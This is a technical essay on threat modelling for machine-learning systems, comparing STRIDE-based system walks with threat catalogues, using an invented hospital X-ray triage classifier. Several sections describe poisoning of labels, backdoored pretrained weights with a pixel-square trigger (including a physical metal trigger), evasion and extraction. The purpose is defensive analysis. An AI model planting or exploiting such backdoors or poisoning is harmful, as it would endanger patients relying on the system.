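# STRIDE-style threat modelling of machine-learning systems compared with threat catalogues

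## Why hazard identification needs a list of threats

Hazard identification is the step in safety engineering where a team works out, before anyone is harmed, which dangerous conditions a system could get into. Threat modelling is its counterpart in computer security, where the team lists what someone who wants to abuse the system could do. A machine-learning (ML) system, whose behaviour is learned from data and not written as rules by a programmer, needs both. An adversary can cause a dangerous condition by interfering with images, labels or model files, and these don't break the way a valve or power supply does.

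Security teams find threats in two main ways. They can go through a system's design and ask what could go wrong at each point, often using a six-item checklist called STRIDE, or they can look up published attacks in a catalogue. The choice matters to safety engineers because the resulting list determines which deliberate causes of harm the team considers.

### Hazards and their causes

The *STPA Handbook*, the manual for a hazard-analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, begins with losses. A loss is anything a stakeholder finds unacceptable, such as a death or injury, damaged property, a failed mission, or a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. In the handbook's example of a nuclear power plant, the release of radioactive material is a hazard because engineers have some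 control over it, while the wind that carries the material towards a town is part of the surroundings. A hazard doesn't always lead to a loss, because the wind may blow the material out to sea instead.

The handbook requires hazards to be kept separate from their causes. "Brake failure" and "operator is distracted" are causes, and a team that lists them as hazards can easily overlook less obvious causes of the same state. The handbook also advises against words such as "accidental" and "unintended" in hazard descriptions because they are vague. Leaving them out helps with security, because a description that doesn't mention intent leaves room for deliberate causes.

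The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a threat broadly enough to include storms and clerical errors as well as attacks. Threat modellers commonly use a narrower sense, something an adversary could do to a system that would cause harm or loss. That sense is more useful alongside a hazard analysis, which already covers accidents. NIST defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat source could exploit, which may be in procedures and internal controls as well as in software. An asset is anything in the system worth protecting. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* lists medical imaging data, ML models and training data as examples. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* adds the safety of users, so a patient's safety is an asset just as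 a password file is.

The state of a system can reveal little about its cause. In one of NIST's examples, a provisioning server, a machine that sets up accounts or equipment on a network, can go off-line because of a denial-of-service attack, a malicious administrator, an administrative error, a hardware fault or a power failure. If a hospital ward depends on the server, the danger to its patients is the same in all five cases. A team that asks only what might fail or who might make a mistake will miss the first two causes, which are deliberate. The causes also need different remedies, since a backup generator and a spare machine deal with the power failure and the hardware fault but not with a malicious administrator who has the passwords to both machines.

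### An X-ray triage system

The following example is invented and serves only as an illustration. A hospital uses an ML classifier to score chest X-rays for urgency. A small program sorts the radiologists' worklist (the queue of images waiting for a doctor) by that score, so a suspected collapsed lung goes to the top and a routine check waits. The radiologists read the images in that order and write their reports. Once a month, the vendor retrains the model on labels drawn from those reports, so an X-ray whose report mentions a collapsed lung becomes an example of an urgent one. Training starts from weights (the model's learned numbers) that the vendor took from a public model hub, a website where people share trained models.

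The system has three hazards:

- H1: a radiologist reads an urgent X-ray too late.
- H2: the system attaches a result to the wrong patient.
- H3: the worklist is missing or stale.

Each hazard can arise with or without an adversary. H1 may occur because a new scanner produces darker images than those in the training data, which lowers the scores, or because somebody alters an image to lower its score. H2 can occur when a technician picks the wrong name from a menu or an intruder swaps two patient identifiers in the image archive. H3 can result from a full disk or a flood of malicious traffic.

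Some of the deliberate causes are specific to ML. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of such attacks, classifies them by criteria that include the stage at which the attacker acts and what the attacker has to control. Five types matter most for a classifier like this one.

In evasion, an attacker alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. The change is often too small for a person to notice. For example, an attacker could make a model give a low score to an X-ray that any radiologist would call urgent.

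Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the training data or labels so that the trained model misbehaves. In the triage system, anyone who can edit radiologists' reports can alter the labels, and monthly retraining gives them twelve chances a year to corrupt the model.

A backdoor is a flaw planted in a model that takes effect only when a chosen trigger appears in the input, such as the small square of white pixels that Vassilev and colleagues give as an example. With a backdoor like this, the classifier could score ordinary X-rays well and still push any image with the square to the bottom of the queue. Someone could have planted it before the vendor downloaded the weights.

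Model extraction means obtaining details of a model's architecture or parameters that its owner meant to keep private. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) also counts reproducing a model's behaviour without its exact parameters as extraction.

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Here an outsider could use it to learn that a certain person had an X-ray at this hospital.

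Evasion, poisoning and backdoors lead directly to H1. Membership inference leads to none of the three hazards, but it does cause a loss, the leak of a patient's private information. The team then has to add a hazard to its list or refer the matter to whoever handles privacy. Extraction is more relevant to safety than it seems. Vassilev and colleagues point out that knowledge of a model's parameters can be crucial to the stronger attacks, so an attacker with a good copy of the classifier could prepare an evasion in private and later use it on the real system.

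### What an analysis of faults leaves out

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that the traditional tools of safety engineering assume accidents come from components that fail or from deviations that make them fail. One such tool is fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back to the failures that could combine to produce it. She argues that this assumption is no longer complete, because software does not wear out. It causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in circumstances where that is dangerous. Her cases are industrial accidents, such as the Texas City refinery explosion, not attacks.

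The argument still applies to evasion. The scanner works, the network delivers the file, the model computes a score as it was trained to, and the program sorts the queue correctly, yet an urgent X-ray ends up at the bottom of the list. An analysis that goes through the parts and lists how each could fail has no row for this, because no part has failed.

Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues (2018) found a similar gap in safety standards. In *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems*, they wrote that the standards generally don't cover security in any detail, so a system can pass certification and remain open to malicious insiders and hackers. They suggested some initial remedies, chiefly that teams consider security while they establish the context and make the first risk assessment, but they did not measure how often certified systems are successfully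 attacked. More recently, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, treats deliberate attacks on inputs, data or models as a source of risk alongside failures of sensing, control and timing.

Deliberate causes need a search of their own, because adding "malicious act" to the table of faults works badly for two reasons that NIST gives. Engineers can estimate how often a disk fails from records of past failures, but an estimate for an attack depends on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target. Unlike failing disks, adversaries also respond to safeguards by waiting, picking a weaker target, using more resources or changing their method, which NIST calls "threat shifting". A threat that is found in this search and goes into hazard identification as a possible cause of a hazard is a threat input.

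The rest of the safety analysis can stay largely as it is. According to the *STPA Handbook*, the model of the system and the examination of its control actions are the same for security or privacy as for safety. The difference comes when the analyst asks why control might go wrong. The handbook lists incorrect feedback, inadequate requirements, design errors, component failures and "other factors". An adversary fits only under "other factors", so someone has to add it to the analysis.

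Threat modelling can in turn identify causes that involve no adversary. In its advice on AI systems, Microsoft asks threat modellers to consider accidental misuse, such as users accepting wrong outputs because the design makes errors hard to spot. Radiologists who stop glancing down the queue because the scores are usually right would be an example, and this cause of H1 belongs with the faults.

### Two ways to get the list

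A system walk starts from the design. The team draws a data-flow diagram showing people, programs, data stores and what passes between them. It marks the trust boundaries, where data or control passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. It then asks what an adversary could do at each asset, flow and boundary. STRIDE supplies six prompts: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For the arrow from the scanner to the classifier, for example, the tampering prompt leads the team to ask whether someone could change an image on the way. Because the questions follow the diagram, they cover the sorting program and the report database as well as the model. But the team will find only the threats its members can think of. Microsoft, where STRIDE originated, recommends it for novices, who might otherwise miss whole categories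 of threat, but warns that it may miss design flaws that can be found only by thinking like an attacker.

In a catalogue lookup, the team takes a published list of attacks and checks whether each one could happen to the system, and through which part. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) contains a compact list from the Japan AI Safety Institute, with eleven major types of attack on AI systems and their possible impacts, such as leaked information or exhausted resources. A lookup lets a team use other people's experience, and Microsoft recommends studying such lists because a team is unlikely to think of every threat by itself. However, a lookup covers only the threats on the list. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, leave ordinary cyberattacks, including those on the platform that runs the model, to other taxonomies, and they do not claim to cover the whole literature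 on attacks against ML.

### Three meanings of "complete"

Whether STRIDE-style modelling or a threat catalogue gives hazard identification a more complete list of threats depends on what the list is meant to cover, and there are at least three possibilities.

System coverage is the share of the system that the team has examined. A team can check it against its own diagram, but it will ask no questions about a part missing from the diagram. Liebl, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* that sensors and motors fit the standard symbols poorly, and that a modeller who doesn't see how to draw one may leave it out.

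Attack coverage is the share of known attacks that the team has considered. This is also easy to check against the team's chosen list, using the version current at the time.

Safety engineers want to know hazard coverage, the share of each hazard's deliberate causes that the team has found. It is the hardest measure to check because nobody has a full list of the ways to deliberately delay an urgent X-ray. The best substitute is recall, the share of threats on a reference list that an analysis found, but its usefulness depends on the quality of that list.

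The triage system shows how far the three can differ. Suppose the hospital's network engineers do a system walk and have never heard of attacks on ML. They visit every part of the diagram and find shared passwords on the image archive, an unencrypted link from the scanner and a server that anyone on the network can flood. This list is useful for H2 and H3. When the engineers come to the weights from the model hub, the tampering prompt leads them to check that the downloaded file matches the hub's copy. The check is sensible, but it gives no protection against a backdoor that was in the hub's copy from the start. The walk therefore misses one of the most worrying causes of H1 despite full system coverage.

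Suppose an ML engineer instead looks up threats in the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues and considers every entry that applies to a classifier. The engineer lists evasion, poisoning and backdoors under H1, but nothing under H2, because the taxonomy leaves out attacks that need no ML, such as an intruder swapping two patient identifiers in the archive. The engineer has covered every applicable attack in the catalogue, yet one of the three hazards still has no deliberate cause listed.

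Merging the two lists would fill both gaps, but some threats combine steps from different lists. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) argues that attacks on a model can begin with conventional weaknesses, and that adversaries can corrupt a model's decisions without attacking it directly. In the hospital, a stolen password for the report database is an ordinary security problem and poisoned labels are an ML problem. H1 results when one leads to the other. The intruder edits reports, the edited reports become next month's labels, and the retrained model learns to score a certain kind of urgent X-ray low. A team could list both problems and never connect them.

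Work that raises system coverage or attack coverage can also do little for safety. A team that records every way to copy the model, or every threat to a component that doesn't affect the queue, raises both figures without finding another cause of H1, H2 or H3.

According to NIST, a risk assessment can start from threats, from assets and impacts, or from vulnerabilities, and the choice can bias the result so that some risks are missed. Its guide therefore suggests a second pass from a different starting point, such as an asset-based pass after a threat-based one. It gives no figures for how many risks the second pass would add.

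## Drawing the system with its assets, data flows and trust boundaries

A system walk starts from a drawing of the system, and a catalogue lookup needs one to show where each published attack would get in. The drawing is usually a data-flow diagram, which software engineers used to analyse systems before security specialists adopted it.

### Four types of element and a line

A data-flow diagram has four types of element. A process is running code that receives data and changes it or passes it on. A data store keeps data, whether for years in an archive or seconds in a cache. An external entity is a person, program or store outside the team's direct control. A data flow is a movement of data between any of these, drawn as an arrow. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* gives a web service as an example of a process, and users and third-party APIs (interfaces through which one program calls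 another) as examples of external entities.

Whether something is an external entity depends on who controls it, not where it is. Course notes from the University of Minnesota describe external entities as things your system interacts with but you don't get to design. In the triage system, the X-ray scanner is in the hospital, but it is an external entity because neither the hospital nor the vendor wrote its software.

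Microsoft recommends labelling each arrow with the kind of data and the protocol that carries it. If the arrow from the scanner is labelled "X-ray and patient identifier, unencrypted", the team can already see that it should ask who could read or change the image on the way.

The trust boundary, usually drawn as a dashed red line, was added later for security work. Microsoft's examples include the boundaries between the public internet and a private network, and between two programs on the same machine. Calls that cross a boundary often need authentication, and the receiver may have to treat the data as untrusted until it has checked them.

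Deciding where to draw a trust boundary is harder, because people mean different things by the line. In *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack, who wrote a 2014 textbook on threat modelling, reports three meanings from an academic paper: the line can stand for a difference in levels of trust, assumptions about what an attacker can do, or the way the parts are deployed. He adds a fourth, in which the line separates principals (people or programs that act under their own identity) by means of a control such as a login.

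The fourth meaning is the easiest to apply. For two neighbouring parts of the system, the team asks who can act in each and what stops them from acting in the other. If a firewall or a separate set of accounts stops them, the line goes there. If nothing does, both parts belong on the same side, however separate they look on the organisation chart. A team might expect a line between the ward computers and the image archive, then find that everyone shares one archive password. Drawing the diagram has then taught the team something about the hospital before it considers any threats. Microsoft similarly advises teams to model AI systems as they really operate, not as the simplified versions in the design documents.

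### The training path

Someone who draws the triage system as ordinary software will probably include the scanner, archive, classifier, sorting program and radiologist, but leave out what determines how the classifier scores an image. *Threat Modeling for AI*, by Intel researchers, explains that developers change the learned rules indirectly, through the training data and settings, and that an attacker can do the same. The diagram therefore also needs the training data, labels, pretrained weights, retraining program and results of validation, which is the testing of a model or its data before use.

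Labels should have their own arrow because they often come from a different source than the data they describe. In the triage system, the images come from a machine and the labels from what doctors wrote. Developers use validation results to decide what data to collect next and which settings to change, so someone who falsifies them can steer the next model. The true results are also useful to an attacker because they list the cases the model gets wrong.

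A drawing can also reveal that a necessary process is missing. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning* includes a sketch of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist language from messages on Twitter. Shostack concedes that the sketch is probably inaccurate about how the messages reached the model, but his point is that there is no data quality process between Twitter and the training data.

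How much of this path a team can draw depends on its position. *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, a Shostack + Friends Blog post about large language models, distinguishes organisations that train their own model, those that operate a model they got from elsewhere, and those that call someone else's model through an API. The triage vendor belongs partly to each of the first two groups, because it downloads weights and then retrains them. The hospital is in the third group. It can see the images it sends and the scores it gets back, but it may not know that the model hub exists.

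### The triage system as a diagram

The diagram of the invented triage system has 21 elements, of which ten are boxes and eleven are arrows. It is an illustration only.

- External entities: scanner, radiologist, model hub.
- Processes: preprocessing (which resizes and standardises the images), inference (which runs the classifier), worklist sorter, retraining.
- Data stores: image archive, training set, model registry (where the vendor keeps finished models).

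The scanner, radiologist, archive and sorter are in the hospital. The hub is outside both the hospital and the vendor's cloud, and all the other boxes are in the cloud. Microsoft's *Visualize risk* lists the flows of an example system in a table that shows whether each one crosses a boundary, and the same layout works here.

| Flow | From and to | What it carries | Boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
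| 1 | Scanner to archive | New X-ray and patient identifier | None |
| 2 | Archive to preprocessing | X-ray to be scored | Hospital to vendor |
| 3 | Preprocessing to inference | Standardised image | None |
| 4 | Inference to sorter | Urgency score | Vendor to hospital |
| 5 | Sorter to radiologist | Ordered worklist | None |
| 6 | Radiologist to training set | Labels from reports | Hospital to vendor |
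| 7 | Archive to training set | Past X-rays | Hospital to vendor |
| 8 | Training set to retraining | Images with labels | None |
| 9 | Hub to retraining | Starting weights | Outside to vendor |
| 10 | Retraining to registry | Retrained weights and validation results | None |
| 11 | Registry to inference | Current weights | None |

Four flows cross the hospital boundary and a fifth enters the vendor's cloud from the hub. Each crossing needs a check on the side that receives the data. The hospital receives flow 4 and can't easily tell whether a score is right, but it can check whether every X-ray has a score and how old the latest score is. That helps with H3, the missing or stale worklist.

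The six flows that cross no trust boundary still need attention. For example, if an intruder swaps two patient identifiers in the archive, flow 2 carries the error to the vendor in a well-formed file.

In flow 6, labels go from the radiologists' reports into the training set, and no process checks them. The sketch of Tay has the same gap.

The drawing is simpler than the real system would be. The starter sketch on Salesforce's training site puts a process between an outside entity and a data store, because in practice some program writes the data. Flows 1 and 6 skip that program, and flow 7 leaves out whatever copies images from one store to the other. The database that holds the radiologists' reports is also missing, so the team would record a stolen password for it as a threat to flow 6. Validation has no element of its own because it takes place inside retraining, and its results go to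 the registry with the weights. A team worried about any of these parts would redraw it in more detail.

If the hospital drew the system without the vendor's help, the whole cloud would appear as one external entity. The diagram would have 11 elements instead of 21, and it would omit the hub and flow 9, the route by which a backdoor could arrive. A hospital that depends on the classifier for patient safety therefore has good reason to ask the vendor for the missing details.

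### Questions about the boundaries

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, November 2019) was written to let security engineers and data scientists, whose skills rarely overlap, discuss attacks on ML without having to learn each other's trade. One part lists eleven threats with defences, and the other sets out three considerations with questions to ask in a security review.

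The first consideration is to assume that an attacker has compromised the training data and also whoever supplies them. Marshall and colleagues called data poisoning the greatest security threat in ML at the time, because there were no standard ways to detect it and because teams depended on public datasets that nobody had vetted. Among other things, they want a team to ask:

- If someone had tampered with the data, how would we know?
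- Who can contribute to the datasets we train from?
- Can we go back to an earlier version of the model and retrain?

For the triage system, the answer to the second question is everyone who can write or edit a radiology report. The answer to the third depends on the training data as well as the registry. If the vendor keeps its old models but overwrites the training set each month, it can restore last month's classifier, but the next retraining will use the same corrupted labels and bring the fault back.

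The second consideration is to identify what the model or product could do that would harm customers, online or in the physical world. In one example attack, an attacker tricks a self-driving car into ignoring stop signs. The questions include what it would take to make the model return a result that leads the service to turn away legitimate users, and what would happen if somebody copied the model. This consideration comes closest to hazard identification, because the team starts from a harm and works back to the attack. The triage classifier only produces numbers, and it affects patients only through the sorter. So the team would ask what it takes to move an urgent X-ray down the list (H1).

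Third, a review team should trace every dependency, including software libraries, data providers, prebuilt models and any service that someone else builds on top of the model. Marshall and colleagues point out that many attacks on ML begin with legitimate access to an interface for querying a model. The team should therefore know which customers have that access and how quickly it could withdraw it. It should also know why it uses each supplier and how it checks that the supplier is trustworthy. In the triage system, the obvious supplier is the hub. If the vendor sold the same service to other hospitals, their staff could also send queries to the classifier, but the diagram doesn't show them.

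Marshall and colleagues put these considerations under a heading about changing the way you view trust boundaries. Two months later, in the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), Shostack welcomed the guidance but found that heading puzzling. He read the advice as considering where the training data come from and noticing the trust boundaries there, which meant keeping track of all the boundaries, and he saw no reason to view them differently. Similarly, he thought one of the review questions, whether the team trains on data that users supply, could be restated as "did you diagram?"

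The triage diagram mostly supports him. Its boundaries follow the ordinary rule and still mark the labels, the past images and the weights from the hub as data to check. But the lines can't express the first consideration's assumption that the supplier is compromised. Under that assumption, data may pass the check at a boundary and still be bad, as when the hub's copy of the weights already contained a backdoor.

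Shostack also worried that so many review questions would suggest that threat modelling is something a security adviser leads just before launch. He proposed putting the questions in the future tense, so that "how would you know?" becomes "how will you know?", and he added one about what the team will do to bring in each new data source. In the triage system, a vendor that asks the question before building flow 6 can include a label check in the plan, while one that asks it a week before launch has to choose between delaying the launch and leaving the flow unguarded. Microsoft's later *Complete AI threat modeling* likewise places the documenting of data flows and trust boundaries in the design phase, though it still refers readers to the 2019 guidance.

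### Starting from assets

A team that starts with boundaries and attacks can overlook what it is protecting. In early 2026 Microsoft advised teams to start with assets instead. Its list of common assets begins with user safety, users' trust in the system's outputs, privacy, and the integrity of the system's instructions and actions. Microsoft says, without giving figures, that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust or correctness, and that failures there do the most lasting damage. It also suggests that teams ask what the system should never do. For the triage system, one answer might be that the sorter must never drop an X-ray from the worklist, though it may change the order.

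A data-flow diagram has no element for safety or trust, so the team has to link these assets to elements it does show. It can do this by tracing backwards from the asset. A patient's safety depends on the order of the worklist (flow 5), the order depends on the score (flow 4), and the score depends on the image and the weights. The weights depend on the training set and the hub. In a system this small, the trace soon reaches nearly every element, but it follows two routes, one through the image and one through the weights. A team that thinks only about the day's images will miss the second.

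For the assets that are specific to ML, the Intel researchers offer a checklist of eight types. The right-hand column is illustration.

| Asset type | What it covers | In the triage system |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Data for the model to process | The X-ray to be scored |
| Outputs | The model's response | The urgency score |
| Output details or explanations | Confidence values, reasons for an output | Any confidence value sent with the score |
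| Dataset | Raw and encoded data, labels, records of origin | Past X-rays and labels from reports |
| Model parameters | Weights, their updates in training, values computed in use | Weights from the hub and in the registry |
| Validation or monitoring criteria | Rules and thresholds for data and models | The accuracy a new model needs before release |
| Validation or monitoring results | Performance reports, patterns of error, signs of drift | A list of conditions the new model tends to miss |
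| Hyperparameters | Settings for the model, the data processing and the training | Image size, learning rate |

The checklist is useful because a team can compare it with the diagram. In the triage diagram, the first five types appear on an arrow or in a store, and so do the validation results, which go to the registry with the weights. The validation criteria and the hyperparameters don't appear because both are inside the process boxes. *Threat Modeling for AI* notes that developers increasingly hand validation to outside specialists with their own tools and infrastructure. If the triage vendor did this, the diagram would need another external entity and at least two more flows across a boundary, one of which would carry the validation results, which list the model's blind spots.

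The Intel researchers also trace how a change to one asset affects another. An attacker who can change the training dataset at will can influence the model, and one who can change validation results can influence the hyperparameters. What an attacker can do to each asset depends on the stage of the system's life. Processes write to the dataset during collection, but training normally only needs to read it, and the deployed system doesn't contain it. Flow 8 should therefore run in one direction only. If the retraining program's account can also write to the training set, the diagram needs a second arrow, because someone who breaks into retraining can corrupt the data for every later model.

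The hub marks the limit of what the vendor can inspect. For components from outside, the Intel researchers recommend that a team write down what an attacker might already have done to them and give reasons for any limit it assumes. These reasons can include the producer's reputation, a documented history of the component, or wide use and study by others. "We downloaded the weights from a well-known research group" then becomes a written assumption that somebody can challenge, which is better than an unexamined arrow on the diagram.

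### Routes that the diagram misses

A diagram shows where an attacker would have to be, as Shostack demonstrated with an X-ray example. Another Microsoft document, on the ways ML can fail, described an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model's prediction changes from normal to abnormal, and it stated that the attacker needs no special privileges. Shostack sketched the system in the 2020 post to show that, even if a copy of the image ends up on Instagram, where anyone can alter it, the attacker can't put it back without permission to write to the store of clinical images. Similarly, in the triage diagram, an attacker who wants a false score has to interfere with today's image or its score, which requires reaching the archive, the preprocessing or inference process, or one of flows 1 to 4.

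But the diagram starts at the scanner, and an attacker can act before that. Suppose the weights from the hub contain a backdoor whose trigger is a small white square. Metal shows up white on an X-ray, so someone without an account on any computer could put a similar square into the image by placing a piece of metal under a patient's gown. Whether the classifier responds would depend on how closely the metal resembles the trigger. *Threat Modeling for AI* lists the physical scene in front of a camera as one place where an attacker can interfere with data collection, but says the attacker can make only limited changes there because later steps select and process the images.

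Liebl and colleagues designed the cyber-physical data-flow diagram to address gaps of this kind. It adds two elements to the ordinary ones. A physical link, such as a microphone or a motor, connects the physical and digital worlds, and an interface, such as Wi-Fi or USB, is a point of communication. The method also includes a separate diagram of the hardware. For the triage system, a physical link at the scanner would give the team a place in the diagram to consider what could enter the image from the patient's side.

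In a test of the idea, 26 students in two groups each had up to three hours to find threats to a small robot that sits on the wearer's shoulders, answers questions and monitors health. Both groups used the same software, but only one had the new elements. In the group without them, 58% left the microphone out of their diagrams and nobody drew the battery. In the other group, 93% drew the microphone as a physical link. The students with the new elements found an average of 49.9 relevant attack scenarios, compared with 27.3 for the others.

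Nearly all of that difference came from the new elements, since the two groups found about the same number of scenarios for the ordinary ones. That fits the idea that people don't analyse what they haven't drawn. However, the software reminded the first group of things like microphones and Bluetooth by offering ready-made symbols for them, and drawing a component automatically led to further scenarios. Liebl and colleagues acknowledge that they would have needed more groups, without the ready-made symbols, to separate the two effects. They also studied only one device, and the number of scenarios doesn't measure how many matter for safety.

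Sion, Yskout and colleagues observe in *Security Threat Modeling* that data-flow diagrams are deliberately simple, which makes them easy to adopt but has significant drawbacks. Faily, Scandariato and colleagues (2020) describe the same dilemma in *Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for security analysis*. The symbols carry too little meaning to reason about easily, but enriching them risks making them less simple. A reasonable compromise for a safety team is to add a physical link wherever a sensor feeds the model and leave the rest of the notation unchanged unless a hazard depends on the hardware.

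Ordinary data-flow diagrams also show little about timing. Microsoft suggests adding sequence diagrams, which show messages in the order they occur, where flows are complex. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (2025), 98 students judged whether listed threats were real or fabricated. Those who already had a sequence diagram considered the data-flow diagram useful, but it made no significant difference to how accurately they judged the threats. The students were checking a finished list, so the experiment didn't test whether the diagram helps people find threats.

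In the triage system, the missing timing information directly affects safety. A false label can enter the training set through flow 6 on the second of the month and have no effect until the monthly retraining. The team can write that interval next to the arrow to show how long the vendor has to find the label before it reaches a model.

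## Enumerating threats with STRIDE and its machine-learning variants

Once the team has a diagram, it can go through the elements one at a time and ask STRIDE's six questions about what an adversary could do to each. A chart shows which questions usually matter for a process, a data store, a data flow or an external entity.

### Six letters and six properties

*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), an article in an internal Microsoft journal, introduced STRIDE as six categories of threat for product teams to look for during design. The article stayed out of public view for more than a decade. In Dark Reading's *20 Years of STRIDE*, Shostack called the article revolutionary because it was the first to give structure to the search for threats. He contrasted it with a paper on smart cards that he and Bruce Schneier wrote around the same time, in which two experts analysed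 a problem and shared their results, whereas Kohnfelder and Garg wanted to help other people find the problems.

Like NIST, Kohnfelder and Garg counted accidents as threats and distinguished threats from vulnerabilities. For example, a weak password on the image archive is a vulnerability, and the threat is that someone alters or steals the images.

Each letter of STRIDE stands for the loss of one security property. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues (2006) explained in *Threat Modeling* that developers want their systems to have integrity and availability, but no programming interface provides either one. Looking for ways a system could lose these properties gives developers something they can do. The definitions below follow *stride chart*, which Shostack (2007) published for people learning the method. The examples are illustrative.

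| Threat | Property lost | What the attacker does | In the triage system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Impersonates someone or something | A program poses as the scanner and sends images to the archive |
| Tampering | Integrity | Modifies data or code | An intruder edits an urgency score |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Claims not to have done something | A radiologist denies having written a report |
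| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposes information to someone with no right to see it | A visitor reads X-rays on an unlocked screen |
| Denial of service | Availability | Denies or degrades service | Malicious traffic slows the classifier |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Gains capabilities without permission | A clerk acquires an administrator's rights over the archive |

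Repudiation matters after an injury, though it may look out of place to a safety engineer because a denial doesn't injure anyone. If a patient suffers because an X-ray waited too long, the hospital needs to find out who or what put it at the bottom of the list, and it can't do that if the system keeps no trustworthy records.

STRIDE's categories overlap. In Hernan and colleagues' example of a sales-reporting system, an attacker deletes a salesperson's computer from the list of approved machines, which is both tampering with the list and denial of service to the salesperson. They call it tampering and advise readers not to get "too hung up over the terminology". That's sensible, because the categories are meant to prompt ideas, and a threat is still recorded even if its category is debatable.

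### Which letters apply to which element

Microsoft at first asked its teams to brainstorm over their diagrams. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008), Shostack writes that brainstorming may work for experts, but that even they have trouble being complete and getting the same result twice. Many of the people doing the work weren't experts, and he assumed that most had had at most two hours of training in the previous few years. He found that the advice to "think like an attacker" meant nothing to many of them, and suggests that security experts try thinking like a professional chef to understand the problem.

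Microsoft's answer was STRIDE per element, in which the type of element determines which letters the team considers.

| Element type | S | T | R | I | D | E | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | X | | X | | | | 2 |
| Process | X | X | X | X | X | X | 6 |
| Data store | | X | (logs) | X | X | | 3 |
| Data flow | | X | | X | X | | 3 |

Most of the pattern is intuitive. An outsider can lie about who they are or what they did. A process runs code, so every type of threat applies to it, including somebody taking it over. Data at rest or in motion can leak, change or become unavailable. Repudiation applies to a data store only if it holds logs, because an attacker may want to delete the evidence. Shostack (2014), in *Threat Trees*, also allows for spoofing of a data flow, although he concedes that this conflicts with how people have taught the method and overlaps heavily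 with spoofing a client or tampering with the flow.

The chart is based on Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard's analysis of vulnerabilities from a public register and from Microsoft's own security response centre, in which threats clustered by type of element. The analysis was still unpublished when Shostack described it. He did not claim that the result applies everywhere, since it reflects the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issues updates, and he suggested that other organisations might extend or replace it. His example of a missing entry is information disclosure by an external entity, which in the triage system would be a radiologist who photographs an X-ray and posts it online. The chart may well have other gaps when a team applies it to a classifier, because it summarises where flaws in Microsoft's software tended to fall before 2008.

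### Visiting elements or interactions

STRIDE per interaction uses the same diagram and threat categories, but the analyst looks for threats to each interaction, which is a combination of an origin, a destination and what passes between them.

In per-element analysis, the team considers tampering with the inference process once. In per-interaction analysis, it considers the process separately as the receiver of an image (flow 3), the receiver of weights (flow 11) and the sender of a score (flow 4). A team that considers these together might think of altered images and forget that altered weights could arrive by another route. However, per-interaction analysis needs a larger table of threats, which is hard to use without a reference chart.

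STRIDE-per-interaction is more detailed than STRIDE-per-element, so people have come to regard it as the version for experts. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, doubt this because the students who used it did slightly, though not significantly, better than those who used STRIDE-per-element. A team new to the subject will still find it easier to start with STRIDE-per-element, if only because its chart is easy to remember.

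### Running the chart on the triage system

The triage diagram has three external entities, four processes, three data stores and eleven flows. Multiplying each by its letters gives the number of cells, meaning pairs of an element and a letter that the team has to consider:

(3 × 2) + (4 × 6) + (3 × 3) + (11 × 3) = 6 + 24 + 9 + 33 = 72

If the vendor also used its model registry to log which version ran when, the team would add repudiation to the threats for that store, bringing the total to 73.

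For the inference process alone, the team might list these threats. Someone could run a fake inference service and send scores to the sorter (spoofing), or change the weights the real service has loaded into memory (tampering). The vendor might be unable to show which version of the model gave a score (repudiation). An intruder could copy the weights out of memory (information disclosure), flood the service with requests (denial of service), or use a flaw in one of its software libraries to take control of it (elevation of privilege).

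The next table lists twelve threats from such a walkthrough, each with its cell. They are examples selected from an invented system, and a real team would find more.

| | Threat | Element | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Poisoned training set | Training set | Tampering |
| T2 | Altered weights in the registry | Model registry | Tampering |
| T3 | Backdoored weights from the hub | Flow 9 | Tampering |
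| T4 | Flooded inference service | Inference | Denial of service |
| T5 | Stolen patient images | Image archive | Information disclosure |
| T6 | Exploited software library in the inference service | Inference | Elevation of privilege |
| T7 | Image refiled under another patient | Image archive | Tampering |
| T8 | Score altered on its way to the sorter | Flow 4 | Tampering |
| T9 | Sorter blocked, leaving a stale worklist | Worklist sorter | Denial of service |
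| T10 | Radiologist's account impersonated to enter reports that become labels | Radiologist | Spoofing |
| T11 | No record of which model version gave a score | Inference | Repudiation |
| T12 | Urgency threshold changed without authority | Worklist sorter | Elevation of privilege |

Some of these placements are debatable. For T12, suppose the sorter flags every X-ray whose score exceeds a threshold that only an administrator may change. A clerk who finds a way to change it has gained a capability without permission, which is elevation of privilege, and has also tampered with a setting, so either label is acceptable. The threshold is inside the sorter and doesn't appear on the diagram, so the team finds the threat only because it checks every process against all six STRIDE categories.

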